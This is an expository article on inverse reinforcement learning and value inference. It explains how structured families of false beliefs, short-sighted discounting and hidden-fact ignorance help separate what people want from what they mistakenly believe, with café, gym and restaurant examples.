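# Structured families of false beliefs as a substitute for extra data in value inference

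## Why behaviour does not separate wants from mistaken beliefs

Value inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists use it to predict how people would respond to an untried policy. Computer scientists, who call it inverse reinforcement learning, use it to give a machine a goal that is hard to write down. The analyst assumes a model of how a person chooses and inverts it to infer a reward, a numerical description of what the person wants, from observed behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both traditions. Its examples include Danish car buyers, whose estimated preferences let economists simulate a cut in the tax on new cars, and Google Maps users, whose trips let engineers estimate how travellers weigh traffic against distance, hills and scenery.

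But people act on beliefs, which can be wrong. Someone who walks to a closed café may love its coffee and not know its hours. An analyst who assumes the person knew the hours must find another explanation for the trip, perhaps that the person likes the walk. One remedy is to collect separating data, observations that distinguish a mistaken belief from an unusual reward. Another is to assume that the person's mistakes take a simple form, such as ignorance of one fact or a misjudged physical constant. The analyst then considers only a belief family, a set of possible mistaken beliefs described by a few parameters.

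### The model of a person who chooses

Both traditions start from a Markov decision process. In each state s, which is a situation the person can be in, the person takes an action a. The dynamics T(s′ | s, a) give the probability that this action leads to state s′. The reward R(s, a) is what taking action a in state s is worth to the person. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks future rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

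A perfect planner would always take the action with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Real people in the same situation do not always do the same thing, so analysts usually assume soft-optimal choice, also called Boltzmann-rational choice. The person picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected value:

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σₐ′ exp Q(s, a′)

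Here π is the person's policy, the probability of each action in each state, and Q(s, a) is the value that the person expects from taking action a now and choosing soft-optimally afterwards. If one of two actions is better by 1, the person takes it 73% of the time; if it is better by 3, 95% of the time. Many versions of the formula divide Q by a noise scale. Here that scale is 1, so rewards are measured in units of the person's own noise. Economists attribute the noise to passing reasons that the person can see and the analyst cannot. Computer scientists explain it differently, but Rawat and Rust show that both arrive at the same formulas.

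What remains is to say where Q comes from. The soft Bellman equation supplies it in two lines:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ M(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

The first line adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the state the person expects to reach. The second gives the value of a state as a smoothed maximum over the actions available there. The analyst solves the pair by guessing V, computing Q from it, recomputing V from Q, and repeating. The guesses converge on a single answer because γ is below 1.

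The most important term here is M, the person's internal dynamics, meaning their beliefs about what follows from each action. Textbook versions use the real dynamics T instead. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) replaces T with M in the model of how the person chooses. T still determines what happens after the person acts, but of the two, only M affects the choice. In one of the paper's examples, a driver who skids on an icy road may have steered almost perfectly for a road with more grip. A person can therefore plan without fault and still act badly, and an analyst who uses T in place of M will attribute the bad outcome to what the person wants.

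### Two cafés

The smallest useful case has one choice and no future. A person chooses each morning between café A, which is worth u to them if it is open and 0 if it is closed, and café B, which is always open and worth a known 1. They believe that A is open with probability p. The expected value of going to A is then p·u, the value of going to B is 1, and soft-optimal choice gives

log-odds of choosing A = p·u − 1

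Suppose the person goes to A on 73% of mornings. The log-odds are log(0.73/0.27), which is about 1, so p·u = 2. This fits a person who is certain that A is open and values it at 2, one who thinks A is open half the time and values it at 4, and one who gives it a 25% chance of being open and values it at 8. Observing ten thousand more mornings would estimate the 73% to another decimal place, but the three explanations would still fit equally well.

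The difference matters when someone tries to help. Suppose a friend knows that A is actually open on 40% of mornings. For a person with u = 2, a trip to A is worth 0.8 on average, so the friend should recommend B. With u = 4 or u = 8, the trip is worth 1.6 or 3.2, so the friend should recommend A.

Analysts usually get around this problem by assuming that the person's beliefs are correct, so that M equals T. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. If A really is open every morning, it gives p = 1 and u = 2. If the person's p is actually 0.25, the analyst understates their liking for A by a factor of four. Manski (2004) wrote in *Measuring Expectations* that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that researchers respond by assuming particular expectations. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of models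 in which firms compete over time, describes an application with significant evidence that Burger King acted on biased beliefs. Imposing unbiased beliefs on the same data made the estimated effects of competition substantially too weak.

The shortage of information gets worse in larger problems. With |S| states and |A| actions, a complete record of behaviour contains |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, since the action probabilities in each state must sum to one. Rawat and Rust count 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| unknowns: a discount factor, the rewards (with one reward per state taken as given) and the beliefs. For ten states and three actions, that is 20 observable numbers against 321 unknowns, 300 of which are beliefs. Rational expectations appeals to people who estimate these models because it removes the beliefs from the unknowns.

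### Any reward fits any behaviour

People can go wrong by procrastinating, misremembering or following habits, as well as by holding false beliefs. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that an analyst who allows for all of these can learn nothing about the reward from behaviour without further assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward, as before, but p now stands for a planner instead of the probability in the café example. A planner is a function that maps a reward to a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and beliefs. A soft-optimal chooser with internal dynamics M is one of many possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst knows both the environment and the policy π perfectly, to set aside the difficulty of learning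 from finite data. A pair is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π, and the analyst's task is to find the right compatible pair.

Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner that makes the two compatible. The proof chooses the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. Watching the person therefore cannot rule out any R. Drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, they also give a lower bound on regret, which is the value lost, measured by the person's true reward, when a helper follows a policy other than the best one. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is a reward for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

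Results of this type usually have a standard cure, which is to prefer simple explanations. The planner in the proof looks contrived, and one might expect a preference for simplicity to remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it (its Kolmogorov complexity), and find that the contrived pairs are among the simplest there are. They construct three. Take a person who always goes to café A:

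- In the pair (p_π, 0), the planner outputs the observed policy regardless of the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere. The person wants nothing and goes to A by rote.
- In the pair (p_g, R_π), the planner is greedy, meaning that it picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else. The person is perfectly rational and wants only to do what they are doing.
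- In the pair (−p_g, −R_π), the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does. The person hates every trip to A and unfailingly chooses what they hate.

All three pairs fit perfectly, and a helper who adopted any of them would learn nothing useful about coffee. Preferring shorter pairs does not rule them out. Any compatible pair contains a recipe for the policy, "apply p to R", so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the three needs only that program and a few extra lines, so in any reasonable programming language they are all within a small constant of the minimum length. A language built to give one favoured pair a one-character name could produce any ranking. Counting running time as well as length still does not rule out the first pair, and it does not rule out the other two under an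 extra assumption about how planners read rewards. Requiring only the reward or only the planner to be simple does not help either, because the first pair has the simplest possible reward and the other two have very simple planners.

A fourth construction is more worrying because it starts from a sensible pair (p, R). The negative of a planner, −p, does with a reward what p would do with the opposite reward, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, which means that whenever (p, R) fits the behaviour, (−p, −R) fits it too. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so a preference for simplicity cannot reliably distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

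The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the pair people would call reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones. Simplicity points away from the truth only if this holds, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. They argue that a reasonable pair must record how strong each bias is (why, for instance, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine), and that people disagree between cultures, and even with themselves, about what counts as irrational. This makes it likely that the reasonable pair is long, but it does not show that a shorter program generates the same behaviour. A sceptic can reply that the reasonable pair might itself be the shortest, much as the laws of physics may be long to write out and still be the most compact account of the events they cover. That reply does not rule out the reversed pair,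 which would be only a few characters longer even if the reasonable pair were the shortest.

In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand can beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want his money and believe she will win, having worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win and believe she will lose, having judged by his confidence instead of the cards. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other and the two beliefs are opposed, but both combinations lead her to call.

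Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst has to add what they call normative assumptions about the planner, the reward or both, and that observation cannot supply these. But they suggest that humans already share such assumptions, since people judge each other's aims and mistakes every day and often agree.

### A belief family as the missing assumption

A belief family is one such assumption about the planner. It assumes that the person chooses soft-optimally given their beliefs, and that their internal dynamics M lie in a set described by a few parameters. In the café example the only parameter is p, the believed chance that A is open. By Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, the person's behaviour is consistent with detesting café A, given a sufficiently perverse planner. The belief family rules this out, because p is a probability and p·u = 2 therefore requires u to be at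 least 2. Economists call u partially identified, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would narrow it to a set without fixing its value.

The family of false beliefs has to be small to separate wants from mistaken beliefs. Suppose a person presses the left button and the machine moves left. They may want to go left, or they may want to go right and believe that the buttons are wired backwards. If the analyst allows every conceivable belief M, mistaken beliefs alone can make the reversed reward fit the behaviour, without assuming a planner that seeks the worst outcome.

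Even a small family of possible beliefs does not settle what a person believes if the reward can be anything. Rawat and Rust point out that the reward R(s, a) = log π(a | s) reproduces any behaviour exactly. With this reward, V = 0 solves the soft Bellman equation in every state, because the action probabilities sum to one. The term containing M then vanishes, so every belief fits equally well. This is a noisy version of the greedy pair, in which a person wants to do whatever they do. Only a reward restriction excludes it, meaning an assumption that limits which rewards are possible, for example that they depend on a few known features. The café example already includes one, since A is worth nothing when closed and B is worth 1.

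At the far end of that scale, the analyst already knows the reward. Rawat and Rust cite Anderson and colleagues' work on professional tennis players, where it is fair to assume that the server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The players' serves are then evidence of how they judge their chances with each serve direction. Even there, the researchers needed parametric restrictions on the beliefs.

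A different kind of structural assumption can also partly separate wants from mistaken beliefs. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) assumes that attention takes effort and that people choose how much to learn before deciding. Under that model, an analyst who has identified the utilities can in principle recover the person's prior beliefs from their decisions, even if those beliefs are incorrect. But if the analyst does not know the beliefs in advance, they can identify one of the utility functions only partially.

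Extra data can also help separate wants from mistaken beliefs. The analyst might watch the café-goer on a morning when a sign says that A is open, so that the choice depends on u alone. The analyst might also ask people what they believe. *Measuring Expectations* argues that economists would do better to elicit people's subjective probabilities than to assume them, and that the answers can also be used to check assumptions about beliefs. A third option is to vary the environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that, for an agent who behaves optimally, a small number of environments can remove all the ambiguity about rewards except the kind that comes from how rewards are written down, such as their scale. That guarantee depends on the agent being optimal, however, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds no matter how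 many environments the analyst observes. They grant that in practice one could tell what Alice wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's hand, but add that reading her behaviour this way already requires many normative assumptions. The café sign also requires an assumption, since it works only if the person reads and believes it. The choice is therefore between a strong assumption about the form of the mistakes, which requires no extra data but may be false, and weaker assumptions combined with observations that someone has to collect.

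Many projects combine separating data with restrictions on what a person might believe. Reddy and colleagues estimate a person's internal model of the dynamics from tasks whose rewards they already know, but they find that several internal models tend to explain the actions equally well. With a single task, the fitted model can predict that every action leads straight to the goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an AI system's internal model can also be left undetermined by its behaviour in one environment, even when the observer sees the rewards. Reddy and colleagues respond by adding tasks as separating data and by requiring the believed outcomes of an action to be ones that some action could really produce. For tasks with continuous states, they also limit the internal model to seven parameters, and they say that a larger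 model would need a better way of constraining it.

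## Assuming the person plans short-sightedly

A family of mistakes about time needs only one parameter. People who put off exercise, or spend what they meant to save, seem to give later rewards too little weight. An analyst can describe this with a discount function d(t), the weight a person gives to a reward that is t steps away. Three forms are common:

- Exponential discounting, d(t) = γᵗ, with a discount factor γ that is too low.
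- Bounded planning, in which d(t) is 1 for the next n steps and 0 after that. The person ignores whatever lies beyond step n.
- Hyperbolic discounting, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), which falls quickly at first and then flattens out.

A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 gives a reward ten steps away 33% of its full weight, close to the 35% given by an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9. At twenty steps the weights are 20% and 12%, so the hyperbolic discounter gives more weight to distant rewards. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) points out that behavioural research suggests hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

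### A low discount factor as a false belief

A discount factor looks like part of what a person wants, not part of what they believe. But a low one has exactly the same effect on choices as a particular false belief. Suppose that 0.99 is the factor the person would use on reflection, and that they wrongly believe everything will end with probability q at each step. Once it ends, they receive nothing more, so that state is worth 0. The future term in the soft Bellman equation becomes

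0.99 · (1 − q) · Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

If q is about 0.09, so that 1 − q = 0.9/0.99, then 0.99(1 − q) is 0.9 and the equation is the same as for a person with correct beliefs and a discount factor of 0.9. Both people assign the same value to every action and make the same choices, whatever the reward. A low discount factor therefore belongs to the belief families of the previous section. The internal dynamics M are the real dynamics T with an imaginary exit added, and q is the only parameter.

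Someone who plans short-sightedly because they overestimate the chance of an early ending would want to know that the chance is smaller, while someone who is simply impatient has no such mistake to correct. To tell the two apart, the analyst needs to observe a choice in which the ending itself brings a reward. For instance, a person who expects to die soon may buy life insurance, which impatience alone gives no reason to do.

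The other two forms can also be read as beliefs about an ending. A bounded planner acts as if everything will certainly end after step n. A hyperbolic discounter acts as if there were a constant danger of unknown size. If the possible rates of danger follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt). But someone who held these beliefs would revise them over time. The deadline would come a step closer with every step, and each step survived would be evidence that the danger is low. Short-sighted planners do not revise, so the deadline stays n steps ahead and the hyperbolic curve restarts from the present each day.

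### Plans that the person later abandons

Because the curve starts afresh, a person's preferences can reverse as time passes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a person with k = 1 who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person changes their mind and takes the $100. Exponential discounting is the only form that never produces such reversals, because a one-day delay always shrinks a reward by the same proportion.

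Skalse and Abate illustrate the consequences with a gym. A person first decides whether to buy a membership, which is worth −1 to them. If they buy, they choose between going home, worth 0, and exercising, worth −16. Exercise brings a benefit worth 30 one step later. The discount function is 1/(1 + t). Seen from the start, the full plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

which is better than the 0 from going home at once. After the person has bought the membership, exercise is no longer a step away, and going on with the plan is worth

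−16 + 30/2 = −1

The person would now rather go home. Their choice at the start depends on whether they foresee this. A naive planner does not foresee their own later changes of mind, so they buy the membership expecting to exercise, and then go home. A sophisticated planner knows they would not exercise, so they do not buy it. Skalse and Abate add a resolute planner, who buys the membership and then exercises because that was the best plan at the start.

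The naive planner's error is a false belief about their own future choices rather than about the outside world. Evans and colleagues express this error in one line of their model. All of their planners choose soft-optimally and discount a reward at delay d by a factor of 1/(1 + kd). To evaluate an action now, a planner must predict what they will do at the next step. A naive planner predicts that they will still value rewards from today's standpoint, at delay d + 1, while a sophisticated planner correctly predicts that they will choose with the delay reset to 0.

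The gym example also shows how easily an analyst can confuse one form of short-sightedness with another. The table lists the choices of six planners with the same rewards and no noise, first when they have to buy the membership and then when someone gives them one.

| Planner | Has to buy a membership | Receives one free |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | buys, then exercises | exercises |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | goes home | goes home |
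| Bounded, n = 1 | goes home | exercises |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1, resolute | buys, then exercises | goes home |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1, naive | buys, then goes home | goes home |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1, sophisticated | goes home | goes home |

Three of the six planners decline to buy the membership. The bounded planner declines because the benefit is two steps away, beyond its planning horizon. A free membership brings the benefit within that horizon. The sophisticated planner and the exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 both go home whether or not the membership is free, so a free membership does not distinguish them. A contract that obliges the buyer to exercise would, because the sophisticated planner would sign it at a value of 1 and the exponential discounter would refuse it at a value of −1.5.

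### When the discount function is known

Skalse and Abate show that knowing how the person discounts would not remove all of these difficulties. They ask what the person's behaviour still leaves open about the reward when the analyst knows the discount function, knows whether the person is naive or sophisticated, and has unlimited data.

Skalse and Abate define a behavioural model for each kind of planner. All three models apply soft-optimal choice to the planner's action values but differ in how the planner values the future. In the naive model, the planner adds to the immediate reward the value of the best plan from then on, discounted from today's standpoint. In the sophisticated model, the planner adds the value of what they will actually prefer to do later. In the resolute model, the values also depend on how much time has passed since the start. These planners do not expect noise in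 their own later choices, whereas those of Evans and colleagues do. Skalse and Abate also require every sequence of choices to end within a fixed number of steps, because a hyperbolic discounter's total reward could otherwise be infinite.

Soft-optimal choice probabilities depend only on the differences between action values in the same state, so a reward change that raises the value of every action in a state by the same amount leaves behaviour there unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that a naive or sophisticated planner's behaviour determines the reward except for one such arbitrary shift per state. They also prove that each possible set of shifts corresponds to a reward that the analyst can compute by working backwards from the end. They leave open exactly how ambiguous the reward is for resolute planners.

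Uncertainty about even one number per state can reverse the advice that a helper should give. In the gym example, a naive planner with k = 1 values buying at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so they buy 73% of the time. Once they have bought, exercise is worth −1 to them, so they exercise 27% of the time. A second naive planner likes buying (worth 1), slightly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from it afterwards (0). They also value buying at 1 and exercise at −1, so they produce the same percentages. A helper who gives every step equal weight would tell the first person to exercise, since the full plan is worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13, but would tell the second to buy and not exercise. The two rewards differ by a shift of 30 in the state after exercise, where the person has no choice to make and so there is nothing to observe.

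This cannot happen when the person discounts exponentially and the helper uses the same factor, because the shifts then leave the best policy unchanged. It can happen when the helper weighs the future differently from the person, as a helper does if it regards the person's short-sightedness as a mistake. Skalse and Abate prove that if the helper discounts exponentially with factor γ and the person gives the next step any other weight, then every reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy for the helper. This holds in any environment with a fixed time limit in which some choice of action affects the chance of reaching some state. If the two weights on the next step agree but the discount functions differ at some later delay, the same problem still occurs in at least one environment.

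Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning alone can be insufficient to characterise such a person's preferences. Their theorems allow every possible reward, and restricting the rewards can make the preferences identifiable. In the gym example, suppose the analyst knows that the fee is worth −1 and going home is worth 0. The 73% and the 27% then give two equations for the two remaining rewards, with −16 for exercise and 30 for the benefit as the only solution.

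### Patient people who cannot see far

Even a good fit to the hyperbolic curve does not show that a person discounts the future. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe people who are perfectly patient but cannot foresee clearly how good a future event will be. Such a person forms a noisy impression of each future reward and combines it with a prior expectation, which can be taken as 0. The less reliable the impression, the closer the estimate stays to 0. Let v be the variance of rewards under the prior, and let the variance of the noise grow in proportion to the delay, as w·t. Bayes' rule then tells the person to multiply the impression by

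v / (v + w·t) = 1 / (1 + (w/v)·t)

This is the hyperbolic discount function with k = w/v. Here k measures how quickly foresight fades with distance, not impatience.

If w = v, this person's average estimates in the gym example match the hyperbolic discounter's. The plan looks worth 1 at the start and −1 after they buy the membership, so on average they too sign up and then go home. But they have no reason to sign the contract that obliges them to exercise. They expect to see the benefit more clearly when it is closer, so binding themselves now would mean giving up a better-informed decision later. A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter expects the later decision to be worse by their present standards, and would accept an additional loss of up to 1 to prevent it.

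Demand for commitment therefore distinguishes noisy foresight from sophisticated hyperbolic discounting. It is less useful with naive hyperbolic discounters, who see no need to bind themselves because they don't expect to lapse. Someone who refuses a commitment device may therefore be either patient with poor foresight or hyperbolic and naive. Gabaix and Laibson's model also predicts that people will appear more patient in areas where they have experience or time to think, and less patient when they are distracted. These patterns could separate the two explanations, because a fixed taste for the present gives no reason to expect them.

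### Inferring how far ahead a person looks

Instead of assuming a value for the parameter, an analyst can try to infer it together with the reward. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, do this for a group of people who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. In a small test problem with two people, for every pair of discount factors they tried, some reward fitted the behaviour exactly. About 40% of these rewards led to large errors on new tasks. When they added a third person, only the true discount factors fitted. If everyone does want the same thing, each extra person adds more equations than unknowns, so data from several people can identify what one person's behaviour cannot.

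A short fitted horizon does not necessarily mean that the person plans short-sightedly. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that when data are scarce, an analyst who assumes a shorter horizon than the true one can infer a reward that generalises better to new situations. The paper recommends choosing the horizon by cross-validation, which tests how well the fitted model predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. This is sensible for prediction, but the chosen horizon partly reflects how much data the analyst had, so it is weak evidence that the person is short-sighted.

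Whether behaviour reveals a planning horizon depends on the task. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) simulates planners who look one, two or three steps ahead. The planners explore a branching tree of hidden payoffs, lose 1 from their total for each payoff they uncover, and then choose a path. In a tree two levels deep, all three kinds of planner behaved almost identically, and the best guess at the horizon was right a third of the time, no better than chance. In trees five and six levels deep, it was right about 70% of the time. Even in the six-level tree, though, two of the three horizons produced nearly the same behaviour. No real person follows the analyst's model exactly, with known rewards, as these simulated planners did.

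Looking further ahead does not always change behaviour in the same direction, either. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) studies a different kind of depth, the number of rounds of "they think that I think" a player reasons through. In a simple version of a negotiation game that researchers have used to measure this depth in language models, a player who does no such reasoning makes the same proposal as one who does two rounds, so no number of observed proposals could distinguish them.

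People's thinking also has limits other than how far ahead they plan. *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning* compared models of people who repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs. In the model that best explained their choices, people forgot some of what they had learned and planned partly myopically, roughly as if the next choice were the last one that could teach them anything. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) explain irrational choices by a limited budget for computation, while *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people with limited memory. Dubey and colleagues also model planners who remember only the last two or the last five payoffs they uncovered. An analyst who allows only for a short horizon may mistake forgetting for short-sighted planning.

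### What the analyst has to decide

The analyst must first decide which form the short-sightedness takes. This choice matters most for advice, because it determines which part of the person's behaviour a helper should correct. If the person plans short-sightedly because they believe in a danger or have poor foresight, the helper should give them information. If they discount hyperbolically, a commitment device may be appropriate, provided they would welcome one. Behaviour alone cannot show that giving the future little weight is a mistake, since a person may simply care less about later rewards.

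The analyst also has to choose a range for the parameter k. In the gym, suppose again that the person is naive and the fee is worth −1, but the analyst does not know k. The same behaviour fits k = 1 with exercise worth −16 and the benefit worth 30, k = 0.5 with −33 and 48, and k = 2 with −9.75 and 26.25. In all three cases the friend should still recommend exercise, so an analyst who only wants to give that advice can leave k open. Recovering the rewards themselves requires a narrower range for k, because the rewards that fit depend on k and grow without limit as it approaches 0. Evans and colleagues assume bounds for k, the noise level and the utilities, put uniform priors between those bounds, and use the behaviour to narrow the values down.

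The last modelling decision is whether to assume that the person foresees their own lapses. Evans and colleagues infer this too, by treating the type of planner as an unknown, though in their restaurant study a single walk often has several explanations. Economists sometimes make foresight a matter of degree. The person weights all future rewards by an extra factor β below 1, and believes that they will use a factor β̂ later. They are sophisticated if β̂ = β and naive if β̂ = 1, while values in between describe someone who expects to lapse but underestimates how badly. This adds a second parameter, but fixing β̂ in advance can distort the inferred values. Suppose the analyst assumes that the gym-goer who buys 73% of the time and then exercises 27% of the time is sophisticated. A false hope of exercising then cannot explain the purchase, so the analyst must conclude that paying the fee is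 worth 1 to the gym-goer. If the analyst already knows that the fee is worth −1, no reward fits the behaviour.

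## Assuming the person does not know hidden facts

A patient person who plans well can still choose badly because they don't know a fact, such as whether a café is open or a box still has food in it. An analyst can describe this kind of mistake with very few parameters if the person reasons correctly from their initial beliefs.

### Planning on a belief

The usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the person cannot see the state directly. They hold a belief b instead, which gives each possible state s a probability b(s). After taking action a they observe something, o, such as a dark window, and update their belief by Bayes' rule:

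b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum allows for anything that may have changed since the last observation. The factor in front of it favours the states in which o was likely. The person then plans as before, except that the belief takes the place of the state:

Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′)

A person who does not know the hidden facts averages the immediate reward over the states they think possible, and considers what they may learn when valuing the future. So they will sometimes go out of their way to find something out.

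A person's internal dynamics can be wrong because they don't know a fact, and the error disappears once they learn it. Bayes' rule determines every later belief, so the analyst needs parameters only for the starting belief. With ten possible hidden states, that is nine free parameters, compared with 300 for the unrestricted beliefs in the first section's ten-state example.

The choices a person makes after learning a hidden fact can also help the analyst. Suppose visitors to a town all have the same tastes and beliefs, and each chooses a café once. Café A is worth u if it is open, which they believe has probability p, and café B is worth 1. The extra walking to check A first lowers the value of the trip by 0.5. If u is above 1 and the visitors expect no noise in their own later choices, checking A first is worth p(u − 1) − 0.5 more than going straight to B. If half of them check, p(u − 1)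 is 0.5, so p = 0.25 with u = 3 and p = 0.5 with u = 2 both fit. But visitors who find A open no longer have to guess, so their log-odds of choosing it over B are u − 1. If 88% of them choose A, u is 3 and p must be 0.25. If A never opens, nobody faces that second choice, and the analyst cannot tell the two explanations apart.

This family assumes that the person updates their beliefs correctly. Suppose someone is 90% sure that café A is open and then notices dark windows, which are eight times as likely when a café is closed. Bayes' rule lowers their confidence to 53%. If they ignore the windows and walk on, still 90% sure, an analyst who assumes correct updating must conclude that they started out about 99% sure, or that they want the coffee more than they do. The family also cannot represent facts that the person has never thought of. The analyst can give a new café a starting probability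 of zero, but this works only until the person walks past it. Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero, so the model predicts that they will keep ignoring the café even after they see it.

### The closed noodle shop

The restaurant study by Evans and colleagues combines ignorance with the short-sighted planning of the previous section. A person walks through a small grid of streets to find something to eat. The options are a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. One branch is slightly nearer to the starting point, and the other lies on the short route to the Vegetarian Cafe. Five components describe the person:

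- a prior belief p(s) about which places are open;
- the utilities U, with one part that each restaurant delivers on arrival and another that follows a step later, so that doughnuts can be tempting now and disappointing afterwards;
- a planner type Y, which is naive, sophisticated or free of discounting altogether;
- a discount rate k;
- a noise parameter α, which multiplies expected utility in the soft-optimal choice rule, so that α = 0 gives random choices and a large α gives nearly perfect ones.

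If θ stands for all five components, Bayes' rule gives the analyst's conclusion from an observed walk:

P(θ | walk) ∝ P(walk | θ) P(θ)

Evans and colleagues use an independent, bounded uniform prior for each component. They replace the continuous quantities with a grid of values, compute the probability of the walk for every combination, and add up the results. This enumeration is exact apart from the coarseness of the grid, but every unknown multiplies the number of combinations. Five quantities with ten values each make 100,000 combinations, and adding an uncertain fact with ten possible values makes a million.

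In one of the study's walks, a person takes a long route to the Vegetarian Cafe, avoiding the doughnut branch on the short route and passing the Noodle Shop, which is closed. If the person knew it was closed, the detour looks like a sophisticated planner's way of avoiding temptation, or like noise. If they did not know, they may have set out for noodles and settled for the Vegetarian Cafe when they found the shop closed. The inferred utility of the Noodle Shop therefore depends on what the person believed. In the model, if the person starts with a strong belief that the shop is open, the walk is most probable when they also like noodles a great deal. If they think it is closed, how much they like noodles does not affect their route, so every utility for the shop fits equally well.

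An analyst who assumes the person's beliefs are correct would learn nothing from this walk about whether the person likes noodles. A restaurant recommendation based on that assumption for the next day, when the Noodle Shop is open again, would miss what may be the person's favourite. The family of false beliefs allows for that possibility, though one walk cannot confirm it.

Under the independent priors, liking a shop is unrelated to knowing its hours, but people tend to know the hours of places they like. An analyst who included this correlation in the prior would give less weight to the explanation that the person loves noodles but did not know the shop was closed.

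### What human judges made of the same walks

Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges in three experiments. They could not check the inferred preferences against true ones because the walkers were figures on a grid.

In the first, 120 people learned that the walker knew all the relevant facts, and saw two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the Vegetarian Cafe. One group then saw the walker take the short route and end up in the doughnut shop, and the other saw the walker take the long detour. Both groups rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. The highest ratings went to giving in to temptation for the short route and avoiding temptation for the detour. These explanations scored higher than a wish for variety, a taste for long walks or a simple preference for doughnuts.

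In the second experiment, the researchers withheld the background information, so the judges did not know whether the walker's beliefs were accurate. In their own words, 31 people explained the doughnut walk and 40 explained the detour. The researchers matched the common explanations to regions of the model. "He did not know about the nearer doughnut shop" became a prior belief below 0.15 that this shop was open, and "he thought the Noodle Shop was open" became a belief above 0.85. For both walks, the model and the judges agreed on the three leading explanations. False beliefs and plain preferences now scored higher than temptation.

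The model ranks temptation lower because temptation explains the walks only for a narrow range of utilities. The walker must like the Vegetarian Cafe enough to set out towards it, but not so much that doughnuts can't tempt them. Evans and colleagues score an explanation by averaging the probability of the walk over all the utilities that the prior allows, which penalises explanations that work for only a few of them. The size of the penalty depends on the bounds the analyst sets. If temptation works only when a utility lies in a band one unit wide, widening the allowed range from 10 units to 20 halves its score on the same evidence, while an explanation that works at any utility keeps its score.

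In the third experiment, 50 people saw the same person choose the doughnut shop twice and the Vegetarian Cafe once, then judged which place the person preferred. Of these judges, 54% chose the cafe. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe, because a naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounter can value the cafe more but still give in to doughnuts on some routes. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and could explain the one cafe visit only as noise.

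The 0.59 is one model's degree of confidence, while the 54% is a share of people. If every judge had been 59% confident and had given the more likely answer, all of them would have chosen the cafe. Evans and colleagues also report a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the 54% is consistent with an even split. The more informative result is that the judges did not simply count visits. If they had, nearly all of them would have answered "doughnuts".

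Agreement with judges is evidence about how people explain each other's behaviour. It supports Armstrong and Mindermann's suggestion that people share assumptions about each other's aims and mistakes, and it indicates that people assume others can have false beliefs and be tempted. It does not show that these assumptions are correct, and Evans and colleagues list finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority for further work.

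### A truck that is not there

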